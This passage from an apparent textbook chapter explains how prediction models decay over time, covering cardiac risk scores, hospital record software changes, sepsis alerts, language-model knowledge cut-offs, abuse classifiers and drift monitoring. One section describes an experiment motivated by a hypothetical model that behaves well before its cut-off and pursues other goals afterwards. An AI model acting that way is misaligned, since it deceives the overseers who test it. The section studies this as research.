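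In *Risk stratification*, Hickey, Grant and colleagues compared predicted and actual deaths in Britain's national register of heart operations. The first row below shows the figures for 317,292 operations, as given in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* by Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023). The rows for older patients come from *Cardiac surgery in older patients*.

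| Patients | Predicted deaths, first year | Predicted deaths, last year | Actual deaths, first year | Actual deaths, last year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All adults, 2001–2011 | 5.6% | 7.6% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Aged 70 to 79, 2002–2016 | 7.9% | 10.6% | 5.1% | 3.0% |
| Aged 80 or over, 2002–2016 | 14.2% | 15.0% | 8.9% | 4.4% |

At the start, the score predicted about 1.4 deaths for every one that occurred. Ten years later it predicted 2.7. Its AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline, so it still ranked patients well even as its risk estimates became far too high.

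Hickey and colleagues attribute the fall in deaths to better surgical tools and better treatment after the operation, and the rise in predicted risk to older patients and more complex operations. Age explains only part of the rise, since predicted risk also rose among patients in their seventies. Van Calster and colleagues mention that surgeons may have become more willing to operate on risky patients because results had improved, which would link the two trends.

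The change in patients is covariate shift, which a model can handle, and the improvement in care is concept shift, which it can't. A rough calculation separates them. If the score's proportional error had stayed at its 2001 level, an average prediction of 7.6% would have gone with a death rate of

7.6% × (4.1 ÷ 5.6) = 5.6%

The actual rate was 2.8%, so the risk for patients with the same recorded characteristics had roughly halved.

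Some of that halving could come from changes in recording. Britain compares hospitals and surgeons by their risk-adjusted death rates, which gives them a reason to record every risk factor a patient has. Hickey and colleagues list "gaming" among the problems with these comparisons and call for further investigation of how the frequency of risk factors differs between hospitals. If surgeons recorded more illness in 2011 than in 2001, predicted risk would have risen even for identical patients.

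An outdated score also makes the comparisons too lenient. By 2011, actual deaths nationally were 37% of the predicted number. A hospital whose patients died at twice the national rate for their level of risk would have had 74% of its predicted deaths, and would still have seemed to do better than expected. The error could also make a worthwhile operation look too dangerous to a patient deciding whether to have it.

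Lowering every prediction would have fixed much of this, but not all of it. In *Dynamic prediction modeling approaches for cardiac surgery* (2013), Hickey, Grant and colleagues let the weights of EuroSCORE's risk factors change over time. The intercept fell steadily, so risk fell for everyone. The weight for an urgent operation stayed fairly stable, but poor heart function and surgery on the thoracic aorta (the chest section of the body's main artery) came to add less risk than the original model assumed.

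The developers replaced the score with EuroSCORE II, which they built from operations between May and July 2010. In *Dynamics in cardiac surgery* (2023), Van Dijk, Leeuwenberg and colleagues tested it on 103,404 Dutch operations from 2013 to 2019. It ranked patients by risk well, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.89, but predicted more deaths than occurred in every quarter. *External validation of EuroSCORE II, additive EuroSCORE, and the STS predicted risk* (2026) reports the opposite problem at one Latin American centre, 2,600 metres above sea level, where EuroSCORE II predicted that 3.1% of patients would die across 1,486 operations and 7.9% did.

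Both results probably reflect differences between hospitals rather than drift, because the errors were there from the start and stayed about the same size. The Dutch researchers found no substantial change in the score's performance over seven years, and the Latin American study found no significant trend in the error from 2019 to 2025. The original EuroSCORE is better evidence of drift because its error grew year after year in the same country.

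### When the software changes

In 2008 the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston replaced its intensive-care record software. The hospital's records make up MIMIC-III, a database that many researchers use to build medical models. To protect privacy, the public version moves each patient's dates to a random point between 2100 and 2200, so most researchers had trained and tested their models on all years mixed together. Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, obtained the real years and could test models on records from later years than the training data.

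The study used 21,877 intensive care stays from 2001 to 2012. The models used data from the first 24 hours of each stay to predict whether the patient would die in intensive care. The inputs were a few demographic facts and 181 kinds of laboratory result and vital sign, each with its own code. The old software stored heart rate under code 211 and the new software under 220045. A model trained on the raw codes treats these as unrelated inputs. After the switch, the heart-rate field it had learned from was empty, and the new readings were in a field that had no data from earlier years.

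Nestor and colleagues also gave the models data on whether staff had taken each measurement in a given hour. So even if nurses had checked a patient's heart rate all day, the old model's input would have shown no checks.

Annual retraining did not prevent the models' performance from falling. For each year from 2003 onward, the researchers trained every model on all earlier years and tested it on that year. They then repeated the test after grouping the raw codes by clinical meaning. Each fall listed below is the largest between the first test year and any later one. The last two models listed are neural networks that process the measurements hour by hour.

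| Model | Average AUC, raw codes | Average AUC, grouped codes | Largest fall, raw codes | Largest fall, grouped codes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The performance of models that used raw codes fell rapidly in 2008, and most did not recover quickly. GRU-D, which has built-in handling of missing values, began to recover after about two years of new data. In the first years after the switch, most of the training data still used codes that no longer appeared in new records.

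The researchers used expert knowledge to group the 181 measurements into 68 categories. One category held both heart-rate codes, and another held blood sugar from finger pricks, serum and whole blood, converted to the same units. This grouping removed about four-fifths of the random forest's fall in AUC, which suggests that most of the fall came from the new codes and not from changes in patients or care. This is one of the few cases in which researchers could separate changes in recording from changes in the world, because they knew exactly what the software had renamed.

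Automatic methods did less well. Grouping codes by the words in their descriptions helped logistic regression and GRU-D somewhat, but not the other two models. A standard method for compressing the inputs did worse than the raw codes.

Nobody could have written the grouping before the new codes existed. But a hospital plans a change of software months ahead, so it can match the old codes to the new ones before the switch. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, recommend doing this for every model that depends on the records. They warn that even a routine update can unintentionally change the definition of an input.

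Drawing training and test cases from the same mixture of years, as earlier researchers had done, would have hidden much of the problem. With raw codes, the random forest had an AUC of 0.82 on mixed years but averaged 0.76 on future years. With grouped codes, the figures were 0.86 and 0.85.

### When the diagnosis codes change

In October 2015 the United States moved from the ninth to the tenth version of the International Classification of Diseases, the system of codes that hospitals use to record diagnoses. A hospital that coded a patient's type 2 diabetes as 250.00 in September coded it as E11.9 in October. *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records* tracked models that use such codes to make predictions. Their performance declined slightly over the years, then dropped significantly from October 2015.

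This change is harder to undo than the one in Boston. A heart rate of 80 is the same quantity under either code, but the two versions of the classification define some diseases differently, so some old codes have no exact match. Finlayson and colleagues recommend retraining the model when the old data doesn't map directly to the new format.

The use of diagnosis codes can also change while the version of the coding system stays the same. *Temporal Variability in Diagnosis Code Distributions Across Extraction Time Points* cites British research in which revised coding guidelines substantially changed how often codes for heart disease appeared. Finlayson and colleagues describe how recorded diagnoses of sepsis rose when American hospitals could charge more for treating it than for other conditions. A model trained on earlier records to predict that diagnosis would have underestimated how often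 it appeared later, even if patients were no sicker.

### Sepsis alerts in early 2020

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment matters. Epic Systems, which supplies record software to many American hospitals, also supplies a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. Epic developed the model on data from 2013 to 2015, according to *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*.

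In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted a sepsis model's alerts from November 2019 to April 2020, with at most one alert per patient per day. They aligned the data by the week of each hospital's first COVID-19 case.

| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
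| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused the alerts because nurses reported too many of them. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the committee that made the decision, call the alerts spurious. They write that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which would be concept shift. Fever was a better sign of bacterial infection in hospital patients before 2020 than on a ward full of people with COVID-19.

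Wong and colleagues are more cautious, because they did not measure whether the alerts were right. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. This is covariate shift, and it would make a higher share of alerts correct. But the cancellations alone cannot explain the whole rise in the alert rate. Even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, the original 953 daily alerts would have been 14% of the 6,634 remaining patients, not 21%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from patients who were sicker than before or who had the new disease.

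Many of those patients probably did have sepsis, caused by the coronavirus. Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, studied five Massachusetts hospitals from March 2020 to November 2022 and found sepsis caused by the coronavirus in 28.2% of admissions with a positive test. In the first months, a third of patients with viral sepsis died, more than twice the rate for bacterial sepsis. An alert for such a patient was correct if sepsis includes the viral kind, but it was of limited use to a nurse whose instructions assumed a bacterial infection.

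Michigan's decision therefore isn't good evidence that the model had become less accurate. A hospital can reasonably switch off accurate alerts if it has too few staff to answer them. The model had also performed below expectations before the pandemic, producing many false alarms on Michigan data from 2018 and 2019.

### Which kidney models lasted best

Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, compared different types of model that predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, during a hospital stay. They built seven models from 2003 admissions to Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals, which treat former members of the US armed forces, and tested each model, unchanged, on admissions from the next nine years.

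All seven models kept their ability to rank patients, with AUCs of roughly 0.75 according to Van Calster and colleagues, but they all came to predict too many kidney injuries. The share of patients with a kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, so a model that still predicted 7.7% at the end would have been 24% too high. Patients were also getting older, and more of them had diabetes or a history of cancer, which may have raised some predictions further. EuroSCORE showed a similar pattern, in which patients became sicker but had fewer bad outcomes.

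The random forest and the neural network performed best over time. Their overprediction stayed small and stable, while the regression models' overprediction grew. Davis and colleagues link the general overprediction to the falling injury rate, and the differences between models to changes in how strongly each input predicted injury.

Davis (2017), in *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, also tested seven models that predict death within 30 days of admission. Here a logistic regression with an L2 penalty, which keeps the weights small unless the data strongly support larger ones, did about as well as the random forest. The models that lasted best were less sensitive to changes in the mix of patients. One possible reason is that an ordinary regression extends the same straight-line relationship to kinds of patient who were rare in the training data, and its errors matter more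 once those patients become common.

This ranking of methods doesn't hold everywhere. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a review from November 2025, describes a study of hospital readmissions that used the medical version of the calibration slope, in which 1 is ideal and a lower number means the predictions are too extreme. On later patients, logistic regression had a slope of about 1, while random forests and a related method had slopes from 0.88 to 0.93. In Boston, the random forest had the largest fall of any model when the software changed, so a method that works well on older patients may still work badly when a column of data is empty.

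Research on newer kidney models has not settled whether they stay reliable over time. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset*, a review from October 2026, includes an intensive-care model that kept an AUC above 0.80 on later patients. But it also cites an earlier review which found that studies of such models rarely reported calibration, the measure that failed in the 2003 models Davis and colleagues studied. The 2026 review concludes that adjusting a simple model to local data matters more than making it complex.

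### Recent tests and large models

Models still decay, although methods have improved since these studies. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes strong evidence that five machine-learning models tested on British heart operations from 2012 to 2019 declined as the patients and the importance of the inputs changed. It also describes four models that stayed effective for more than a year after training and then gradually got worse.

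*Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) trained models on records from Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, and tested them on later years at Duke, in North Carolina. A model trained on a single year lost 11.5% of its performance within two years. ADAPT, the method the paper proposes, lost 2.6%. Another method, Maximin, lost only 1.8% over eight years, but it started with the weakest performance, so a model that barely decays can still be a poor choice. The single-year model's rapid decline is a reason for caution about both versions of EuroSCORE, whose developers used about three months of data each time.

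Models already in use fail in the same order as the older ones. *Validation is not enough* (2026) followed several clinical systems after hospitals had introduced them and found that their calibration got worse while their AUC stayed acceptable, often for a long time. The decline was more closely associated with missing inputs, late data and changes in which fields were available than with changes in patients' characteristics or in how common the outcome was. This association doesn't prove cause, but it fits what happened in Boston, where the records changed more than the patients did.

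Some developers now start with a foundation model, a large neural network that learns general patterns from many patients' records, and then adapt it to a particular prediction. One such model, MOTOR, was trained on 55 million patient records, according to *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025). Training on so many records might make a model less dependent on one hospital's practices in a single year. *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift* (2023) found that predictions from adapted foundation models held up better over time.

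More recent evidence is less encouraging, though it concerns a change of place rather than time. *Foundation models for electronic health records* (2025) found that predictions built on a foundation model can get much worse on a new dataset, and that further training on the new data can reduce the decline. But a hospital that replaces its software may produce records as unfamiliar as another hospital's, and earlier researchers had used the Boston switch as a stand-in for a move between hospitals. Making a model larger would not by itself enable it to recognize that code 220045 means heart rate.

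### When treatment prevents the predicted outcome

A model can also appear less accurate when its warnings help doctors prevent what it predicted. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) gives the example of a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond to a warning with fluids and a steroid, and the patient's blood pressure never drops, so the warning looks like a false alarm in the records.

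Suppose the model correctly estimates that, without extra treatment, 100 patients have a 40% risk and another 900 have a 5% risk. Doctors treat the 100, which halves their risk.

| Group | Patients | Predicted events | Events without extra treatment | Events with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High risk | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Low risk | 900 | 45 | 45 | 45 |

The model now predicts 85 events when 65 occur, and its AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.61, but it is still a sound guide to who needs treatment. Retraining it on the new records would bring back the problem of performative prediction. The model would learn that the first group has a 20% risk, and a hospital that treats only patients above 25% would stop treating the people who need it most.

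The objection is sound, but it doesn't explain most of the decay described above. Davis and colleagues built their kidney models years later from old records, so no doctor in 2008 could have acted on the predictions. The same is true of the Boston models. The evidence of decay in the Epic sepsis model was a rise in alerts, not a fall in sepsis among flagged patients. An alert can prevent the predicted outcome only if the response to it works, and Wong and colleagues wrote in 2021 that nobody had shown that such warning systems reliably improved patients' outcomes.

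The argument that a model's success made it inaccurate is strongest for EuroSCORE, which surgeons did use. Hickey and colleagues cite a 50% fall in risk-adjusted deaths associated with Britain's programme of collecting and comparing surgical results. If the comparisons pushed surgeons to improve, the score contributed to the fall in deaths that made its predictions too high. But new tools and better aftercare arrived in the same years, and the national figures cannot separate their effect from the programme's. Whatever the cause, the 1995 estimate was too high for patients in 2011.

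Acting on a prediction can also make a model look better than it is. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) considers treatments that doctors reserve for patients with a good predicted outcome, such as ventilators during a shortage. Suppose a model gives a group of patients an 80% chance of dying, and doctors therefore withhold ventilators from them. If 80% then die, the model appears perfectly calibrated, even if half the group would have survived on a ventilator.

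## Language models after their training data end

A language model learns from a large collection of text, mostly web pages, to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text before it. In the notation used earlier, X is the preceding text and Y is the next token. When Jacinda Ardern became prime minister of New Zealand in late 2017, the correct continuation of "The prime minister of New Zealand is" changed, which is an example of concept shift.

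A language model's developer stops collecting training text at some point and usually publishes a date, called the knowledge cut-off, after which the model should have little or no information. This date can be a poor guide to what the model has learned. The training period is easy to establish for a model trained on court or hospital records, which are normally dated, but harder for one trained on web pages, which are often undated.

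### Stated and effective cut-offs

Most developers draw on Common Crawl, a free archive that publishes a new collection of web pages about once a month. Each collection also holds old pages and copies of pages that have since changed. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, therefore define a model's effective cut-off for a source as the date of the version that the model matches most closely. Their example is someone who asks for tax advice from a model with a stated cut-off of 2023, when its version of the tax code dates from 2022.

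Suppose a page of tax rates changes every January, and a developer trains a model on one crawl from each year from 2019 to 2023. Each crawl contains the current version of the page and one leftover copy of every earlier version since 2019. Of the 15 copies in the combined data, five are the 2019 version and one is the 2023 version, so the model trains on the oldest rates five times as often as on the newest.

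To measure effective cut-offs, Cheng and colleagues collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023. They then calculated each model's perplexity on every version:

perplexity = exp(−average of log P(next token | earlier tokens))

A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The month with the lowest average perplexity is the effective cut-off. The method does not require access to the training data, but the researchers chose models whose data they could mostly inspect, so they could check the results.

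| Model | Newest relevant training data | Effective cut-off for Wikipedia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia | Wikipedia, March 2020 | March 2020 |
| FalconRW | Web pages, February 2023 | About January 2020 |
| RedPajamas | Wikipedia, March 2023 | Mid-2019 |

Pythia's training data included the March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times. A version of Pythia trained without the duplicates had an earlier effective cut-off. RedPajamas included a complete recent copy of Wikipedia, but more than 80% of its Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023. FalconRW's developers excluded Wikipedia's own site, but copies on other sites got through. Software that removes duplicates often misses pages that differ only in their spacing or citation numbers.

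This method compares the wording of articles, so it does not show which facts a model will give when asked. The lowest point is also often broad, and Cheng and colleagues advise reading it as a range of dates.

Training data also underrepresents the last months before a cut-off, because people keep writing about an event for years. Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, trained models on web pages month by month. The models often predicted the facts in a given month's Wikipedia best after training on pages from years later. Li and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because the crawls pick up changes to Wikipedia late.

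### What developers stated in late 2026

Some documentation now gives separate dates for the end of a model's training data and the end of its reliable knowledge. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic lists July 2025 and February 2025 respectively. *FinCutBench* (2026), which tests models' knowledge of finance, also placed the end of the model's reliable knowledge in February 2025. For Google's Gemini, the official and measured dates were both March 2026. OpenAI's official dates for its Sol and Astra models, 16 February and 30 April 2026, were somewhat earlier than the measurements suggested.

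Developers of models with downloadable weights often give less information about cut-off dates. *FinCutBench* found no explicit cut-off for the four Qwen models it tested. For DeepSeek V4.1, it found a date of May 2025 for some of the base model's materials and a crawl period of roughly 2024 to 2026, but no overall date for the latest update. *Re-Search* (2026) uses an outside estimate of December 2024 for another Qwen model without a stated cut-off. A buyer who compares stated dates across companies may therefore be comparing the end of data collection for one model with the end of reliable knowledge for another.

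### Prediction errors on later text

Even when researchers know the cut-off exactly, later text is harder for a model to predict. In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of identical models on equal amounts of text. One model in each pair had no text from after September 2017, while the other also trained on text from 2018 and 2019. The researchers tested both on documents from those two years that were in neither model's training data.

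| Text | Perplexity, newer training data | Perplexity, older training data | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News | 21.1 | 22.5 | 6% |
| Larger news collection | 18.4 | 21.3 | 16% |
| Scientific abstracts | 21.4 | 23.1 | 8% |

The gap grew as the test documents got newer. Its size also depends on the comparison model. Text from the test period made up 35% of that model's training text in the larger news collection and 6% in the smaller one.

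The errors were much larger for words that had recently appeared or become common, such as "Novichok". For 287 such words in the smaller news collection, the older model's perplexity was 110, compared with 22 for all words. A model about 60% larger made better predictions overall but got worse at the same rate. By late 2019, the smaller model trained on newer data outperformed it.

Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Time Waits for No One!*, tested whether such changes affect practical tasks. They took GPT-2, an early language model, trained it further on labelled examples from one period and tested it on examples from another. For most of their eight tasks they measured the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's positive labels that are right) with recall (the share of true positives that it finds):

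F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Over five years, the score fell by as much as 40 points for identifying a politician's party from a tweet, and by as little as 1 point for predicting the star rating of a Yelp review. On tweets from 2020, a model trained on labelled examples from 2015 scored 48, about the same as guessing, while one trained on labelled examples from 2020 scored 78. Extra training on unlabelled tweets from 2020 raised the score of the model with 2015 labels to only 51.

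Part of this is label shift, because Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015 and the reverse was true by 2020. But the link between words and party probably changed too, since an attack on the president was more likely to come from a Republican in 2015 and from a Democrat in 2020. Unlabelled tweets show which words people now use, but not which party uses them.

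### Continual pretraining

Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so developers also update existing models with newer text, a method called continual pretraining. Li and colleagues, most of them at Apple, tested this on 114 Common Crawl collections from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained models with 3 billion parameters on the first month and then updated them one month at a time. For comparison, they trained seven models from scratch, one about every two years, each on all the data available by then.

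A model updated only on new text tends to forget older text. One remedy is replay, which mixes old text into each update. If α is the new month's share of the training text in month t, each earlier month supplies

(1 − α) ÷ (t − 1)

With α = 1/t, all months count equally, so the last of the 114 months supplies less than 1% of the text in its own update. With α = 1/2, the newest month supplies half the text in each update.

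The table shows how much higher each method's perplexity was than that of a model trained on all the data up to July 2024. The percentages are converted from the study's logarithmic scores. Both replay methods also made smaller adjustments to the model in later months.

| Method | Earlier months | Same month | Later months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New text only | 8.5% | −1.1% | 15.6% |
| Replay, half new text | −0.2% | 1.6% | 16.6% |
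| Replay, all months equal | −0.3% | 5.1% | 18.1% |
| Retraining from scratch every two years | −0.3% | 3.8% | 17.7% |

Replay with half new text about matched retraining on earlier months and did better on the other two measures, while using 2.6 times less computing. But no method did well on later months. Continual pretraining helps because it makes frequent updates cheaper, and it doesn't make a model much better at handling text written after its last update. (Retraining schedules for other kinds of models come under *Correcting for drift*.)

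The best mix also depends on the subject. Replay helped models predict answers to mathematics questions and the documentation for NumPy, a programming library from the 1990s. It hurt their predictions for PyTorch, a library released in 2016, because replay uses part of the training on pages from before PyTorch existed. Nearly all the time-based results are perplexities, which do not measure how often an updated model would answer a question correctly. The researchers used them because they could not find accuracy tests that gave a clear signal with models of this size.

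### Abuse classifiers and changes in meaning

Some everyday words become insults but keep their old meanings. In *HALTT*, Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) compiled 19 words with both neutral and derogatory senses, and they give "snowflake" and "ratchet" as examples of the pattern. Another example is "gammon", the word for a kind of ham, which became a political insult in Britain. Platforms that filter posts with a fixed list of words can miss new insults and flag harmless uses of listed words, as *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025) explains.

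Classifiers trained on labelled posts also get worse with time. In *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, Jin, Mu and colleagues (2023) trained and tested language models on five sets of posts. They first split each set at random, then repeated the test with the oldest 70% of posts for training and the newest 15% for testing.

| Posts | Time span | F1, random split | F1, newest posts |
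| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English, sexism and racism | 33 months | 83.3 | 66.3 |
| Italian, hate speech | 26 months | 74.9 | 65.1 |
| Spanish, hate speech | 10 months | 73.4 | 72.7 |
| Chinese, sexism | 8 years | 77.5 | 76.8 |
| English, general abuse | 10 days | 88.5 | 88.0 |

A model that had already trained on 11 other sets of hateful and toxic posts did better on the first set, but its score still fell from 87.6 to 74.7. It found 84% of the abusive tweets in the random split but only 40% of those in the newest posts. The tweets it flagged were abusive slightly more often in the newest posts (88%) than in the random split (83%), so the lower score came almost entirely from abuse it missed.

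The words most associated with abuse in the newest tweets were "kat", "#mkr" and "andre". They refer to *My Kitchen Rules*, an Australian cooking contest, and its contestants, who hardly appeared in the older tweets. The model often missed abuse when the tweet mentioned only a contestant's name, but was more likely to catch it when the tweet also contained a word like "girls" or "blondes".

This is a change of topic more than a change in what words mean, and it was larger because the researchers had used the programme's name as a search term when collecting the tweets. The Chinese dataset's creators searched for general terms such as "feminism", and the score for those posts barely fell in eight years. Removing topic-specific words from the English tweets narrowed the gap between the two tests from 12.9 to 9.7 points, but only because the score on the random split fell further than the score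 on the newest posts.

*Time of your hate* (Florio, Basile and Patti, 2020) found that an Italian hate-speech model was also highly sensitive to the age of its labelled examples. When the examples came from a suitable time window, the model's performance improved and it needed fewer of them than a traditional classifier did.

Newer language models can classify posts without labelled examples. In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 3,000 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. GPT-4o, the best of them, had an F1 score of 0.76 for hateful posts from 2017 and 0.60 for those from 2022, even though its training data ran to October 2023. Di Bonaventura and colleagues argue that models rely too much on older associations, such as "gammon" meaning ham, because these are more common in the training data.

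A change in the base rate could explain most of that fall. One weak model in the study, FLAN-T5-small, scored zero on hateful posts in every year, apparently because it labelled nearly everything non-hateful. If s is the share of posts that are not hateful, such a model's F1 score on those posts is

2s ÷ (1 + s)

Its scores of 0.671 for 2017 and 0.828 for 2022 imply that s, the share of posts that were not hateful, rose from about 50% to 71%. GPT-4o's scores for 2017 then imply that it caught about 81% of hateful posts and wrongly flagged about 31% of the others. If these rates had stayed the same, the smaller share of hateful posts alone would have lowered its F1 score from 0.76 to about 0.63. By the same calculation, GPT-4o still caught about 81% of hateful posts in 2022 but wrongly flagged about 36% of the others.

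In a second test, Di Bonaventura and colleagues replaced one word in each of 341 sentences with a recent word with the same meaning. Six of the 20 models changed their label more than 10% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 9% of the time. Some of these labels might have changed even if the replacement had been a familiar word.

None of these studies isolates a change in norms, where people judge the same words differently although the meaning hasn't changed. Franzese and colleagues describe a related problem with older text, which is that language models tend to treat words that are offensive now as if they always had been. A model with recent training data could therefore misjudge a newspaper from 1900.

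### Questions labelled 2024 to 2027

Frequent retraining can fix a model's failures on the newest data without preventing the same failure a year later. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a small model to have this problem. They put a label such as "Year: 2025" in front of multiple-choice science questions that had nothing to do with the year.

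The researchers first trained the model on example answers that each followed one of three rules. The rule "Cutoff-2024" is to answer questions labelled 2024 and refuse later ones, while "Cutoff-2025" and "Cutoff-2026" extend the limit to 2025 and 2026. The examples were 80% Cutoff-2024, 15% Cutoff-2025 and 5% Cutoff-2026. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, first on questions labelled 2025 and then on questions labelled 2026.

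| Stage | Most common rule | How often the model followed it | Accuracy on 2027 questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After the examples | Cutoff-2024 | 78% | 0% |
| After training on 2025 | Cutoff-2025 | 81% | 0% |
| After training on 2026 | Cutoff-2026 | 96% | 0% |

A simplified version of the mathematics explains why the model moved forward only one year at a time. Let wᵢ be the share of answers that follow rule i, rᵢ the rule's average reward, and r̄ the average reward over all answers. Training changes each rule's strength (the logarithm of its share, up to a constant) at a rate of

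wᵢ × (rᵢ − r̄)

Suppose that answering earns 1 and refusing earns 0. On questions labelled 2025, Cutoff-2024 earns 0 and the other two rules earn 1, so r̄ is 0.20. The initial rates are

- Cutoff-2024: 0.80 × (0 − 0.20) = −0.16
- Cutoff-2025: 0.15 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.12
- Cutoff-2026: 0.05 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.04

Cutoff-2025 and Cutoff-2026 do equally well on these questions, but Cutoff-2025 grows three times as fast because it started out more common. The next round of training rewards only Cutoff-2026.

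The experiment shows that a model can do well on each year of data it has just trained on and still do badly on the next year's. A developer who tested this model only on the most recent training year would see an improvement every time, but the model would still refuse everything labelled 2027.

This result doesn't show that ordinary models behave this way. All three rules refuse questions labelled 2027, so the researchers built the 0% into the design. If the examples had included a rule that answers in every year, training on 2025 would have rewarded it as much as Cutoff-2025, and the outcome would have depended on which was more common at the start. Outdated knowledge doesn't explain the refusals either, since the questions were the same under every label. When designing the test, Barzdukas and colleagues had in mind a hypothetical model that behaves well on tasks from before its cut-off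 and pursues other goals afterwards. They present their result as proof that such a pattern is possible and do not estimate how likely it is.

### Search tools and dates in the prompt

A model doesn't need to have learned a fact in training if the fact is in its prompt, the text it receives before answering. Lazaridou and colleagues tested this with questions about news from 2009. Two models, one with training data ending in 2008 and the other in 2009, both had an F1 score of 0.47 when the prompt included the relevant article. Without an article, models answering questions about who held government posts in 2019 did much worse if their training data ended years earlier.

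Search tools put current web pages in the prompt, which can correct many outdated facts. But the 2009 test was easier than a real search because the researchers supplied the right article. A real search may return an old page. The model may also answer without searching, for example by giving a tax rate it learned from hundreds of old pages.

Developers can also put today's date in the prompt. This lets a model work out what "last year" means and, if it has the right cut-off date, how long ago its training data ended. Models often get their cut-off wrong. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compared the cut-offs models gave with those from their developers and from its own tests. Claude 3 Opus gave 2021, but Anthropic's date was August 2023. Claude Sonnet 4 gave April 2024, but Anthropic's date was January 2025. DeepSeek-V3 gave September 2023, but the tests suggested July 2024.

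Even a user who knows a model's correct cut-off can't tell from it which answers are out of date. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested small OLMo 2 models on 18 facts that change from time to time, with three wordings for each. Some answers were current for the models' cut-off of about 2023, while others were years old, invented or missing. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (2025) found that a model can also attach the wrong date to a correct answer. A user who relies on that date could misjudge whether the answer is still current.

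When researchers test forecasts on past events, the model may already have learned the outcome. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge can extend a few months past its stated cut-off. The paper suggests using only events from after the model's release, although a developer can still add newer information through the prompt. It also describes a model that denied knowing about anything from November 2023 onward. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) tests separately whether a model claims to know each of 2,226 facts and whether it gives the right answer.

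Barzdukas and colleagues write that if failures tied to the year turn out to be reasonably likely, developers should minimize clues about time in prompts. This precaution conflicts with adding the date, and an assistant that has to look up this year's tax rates needs to know what year it is.

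## Detecting drift

An organisation that uses a model can see the inputs for new cases immediately, but it may wait years for the outcomes, and for some people it never learns them. Comparing new inputs with old ones can therefore reveal a change within days, although that change may not make the predictions worse. The organisation can measure directly whether the predictions have got worse by comparing them with outcomes, but it has to wait for those outcomes. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of research and industry practice, describes the same trade-off.

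### The population stability index

Lenders commonly use the population stability index (PSI) to check whether the people they score still resemble the people in the training data. An analyst divides the scores, or the values of one input, into bins and compares the share of cases in each:

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) × ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of training cases in bin i, and qᵢ is the share of new cases. The index is 0 if the shares match and grows as they differ more. Analysts usually take no action if the index is below 0.1, look more closely if it is from 0.1 to 0.25, and consider replacing the model if it is higher.

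In the earlier example of 1,200 people with high or low scores, label shift lowered the share of high scores from 50% to 43.75%. The index is

(0.4375 − 0.5) × ln(0.4375 / 0.5) + (0.5625 − 0.5) × ln(0.5625 / 0.5) = 0.016

That is less than a sixth of the lowest alarm level, although only 43% of the people to whom the tool gives a 60% risk now reoffend. The other changes in the same example give these results:

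| What changed | Share of high scores | PSI | Recorded reoffending in the "60%" group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label shift | 43.75% | 0.016 | 43% |
| Covariate shift | 12.5% | 0.73 | 60% |
| Concept shift | 50% | 0 | 30% |
| Recording change | 50% | 0 | 37.5% |

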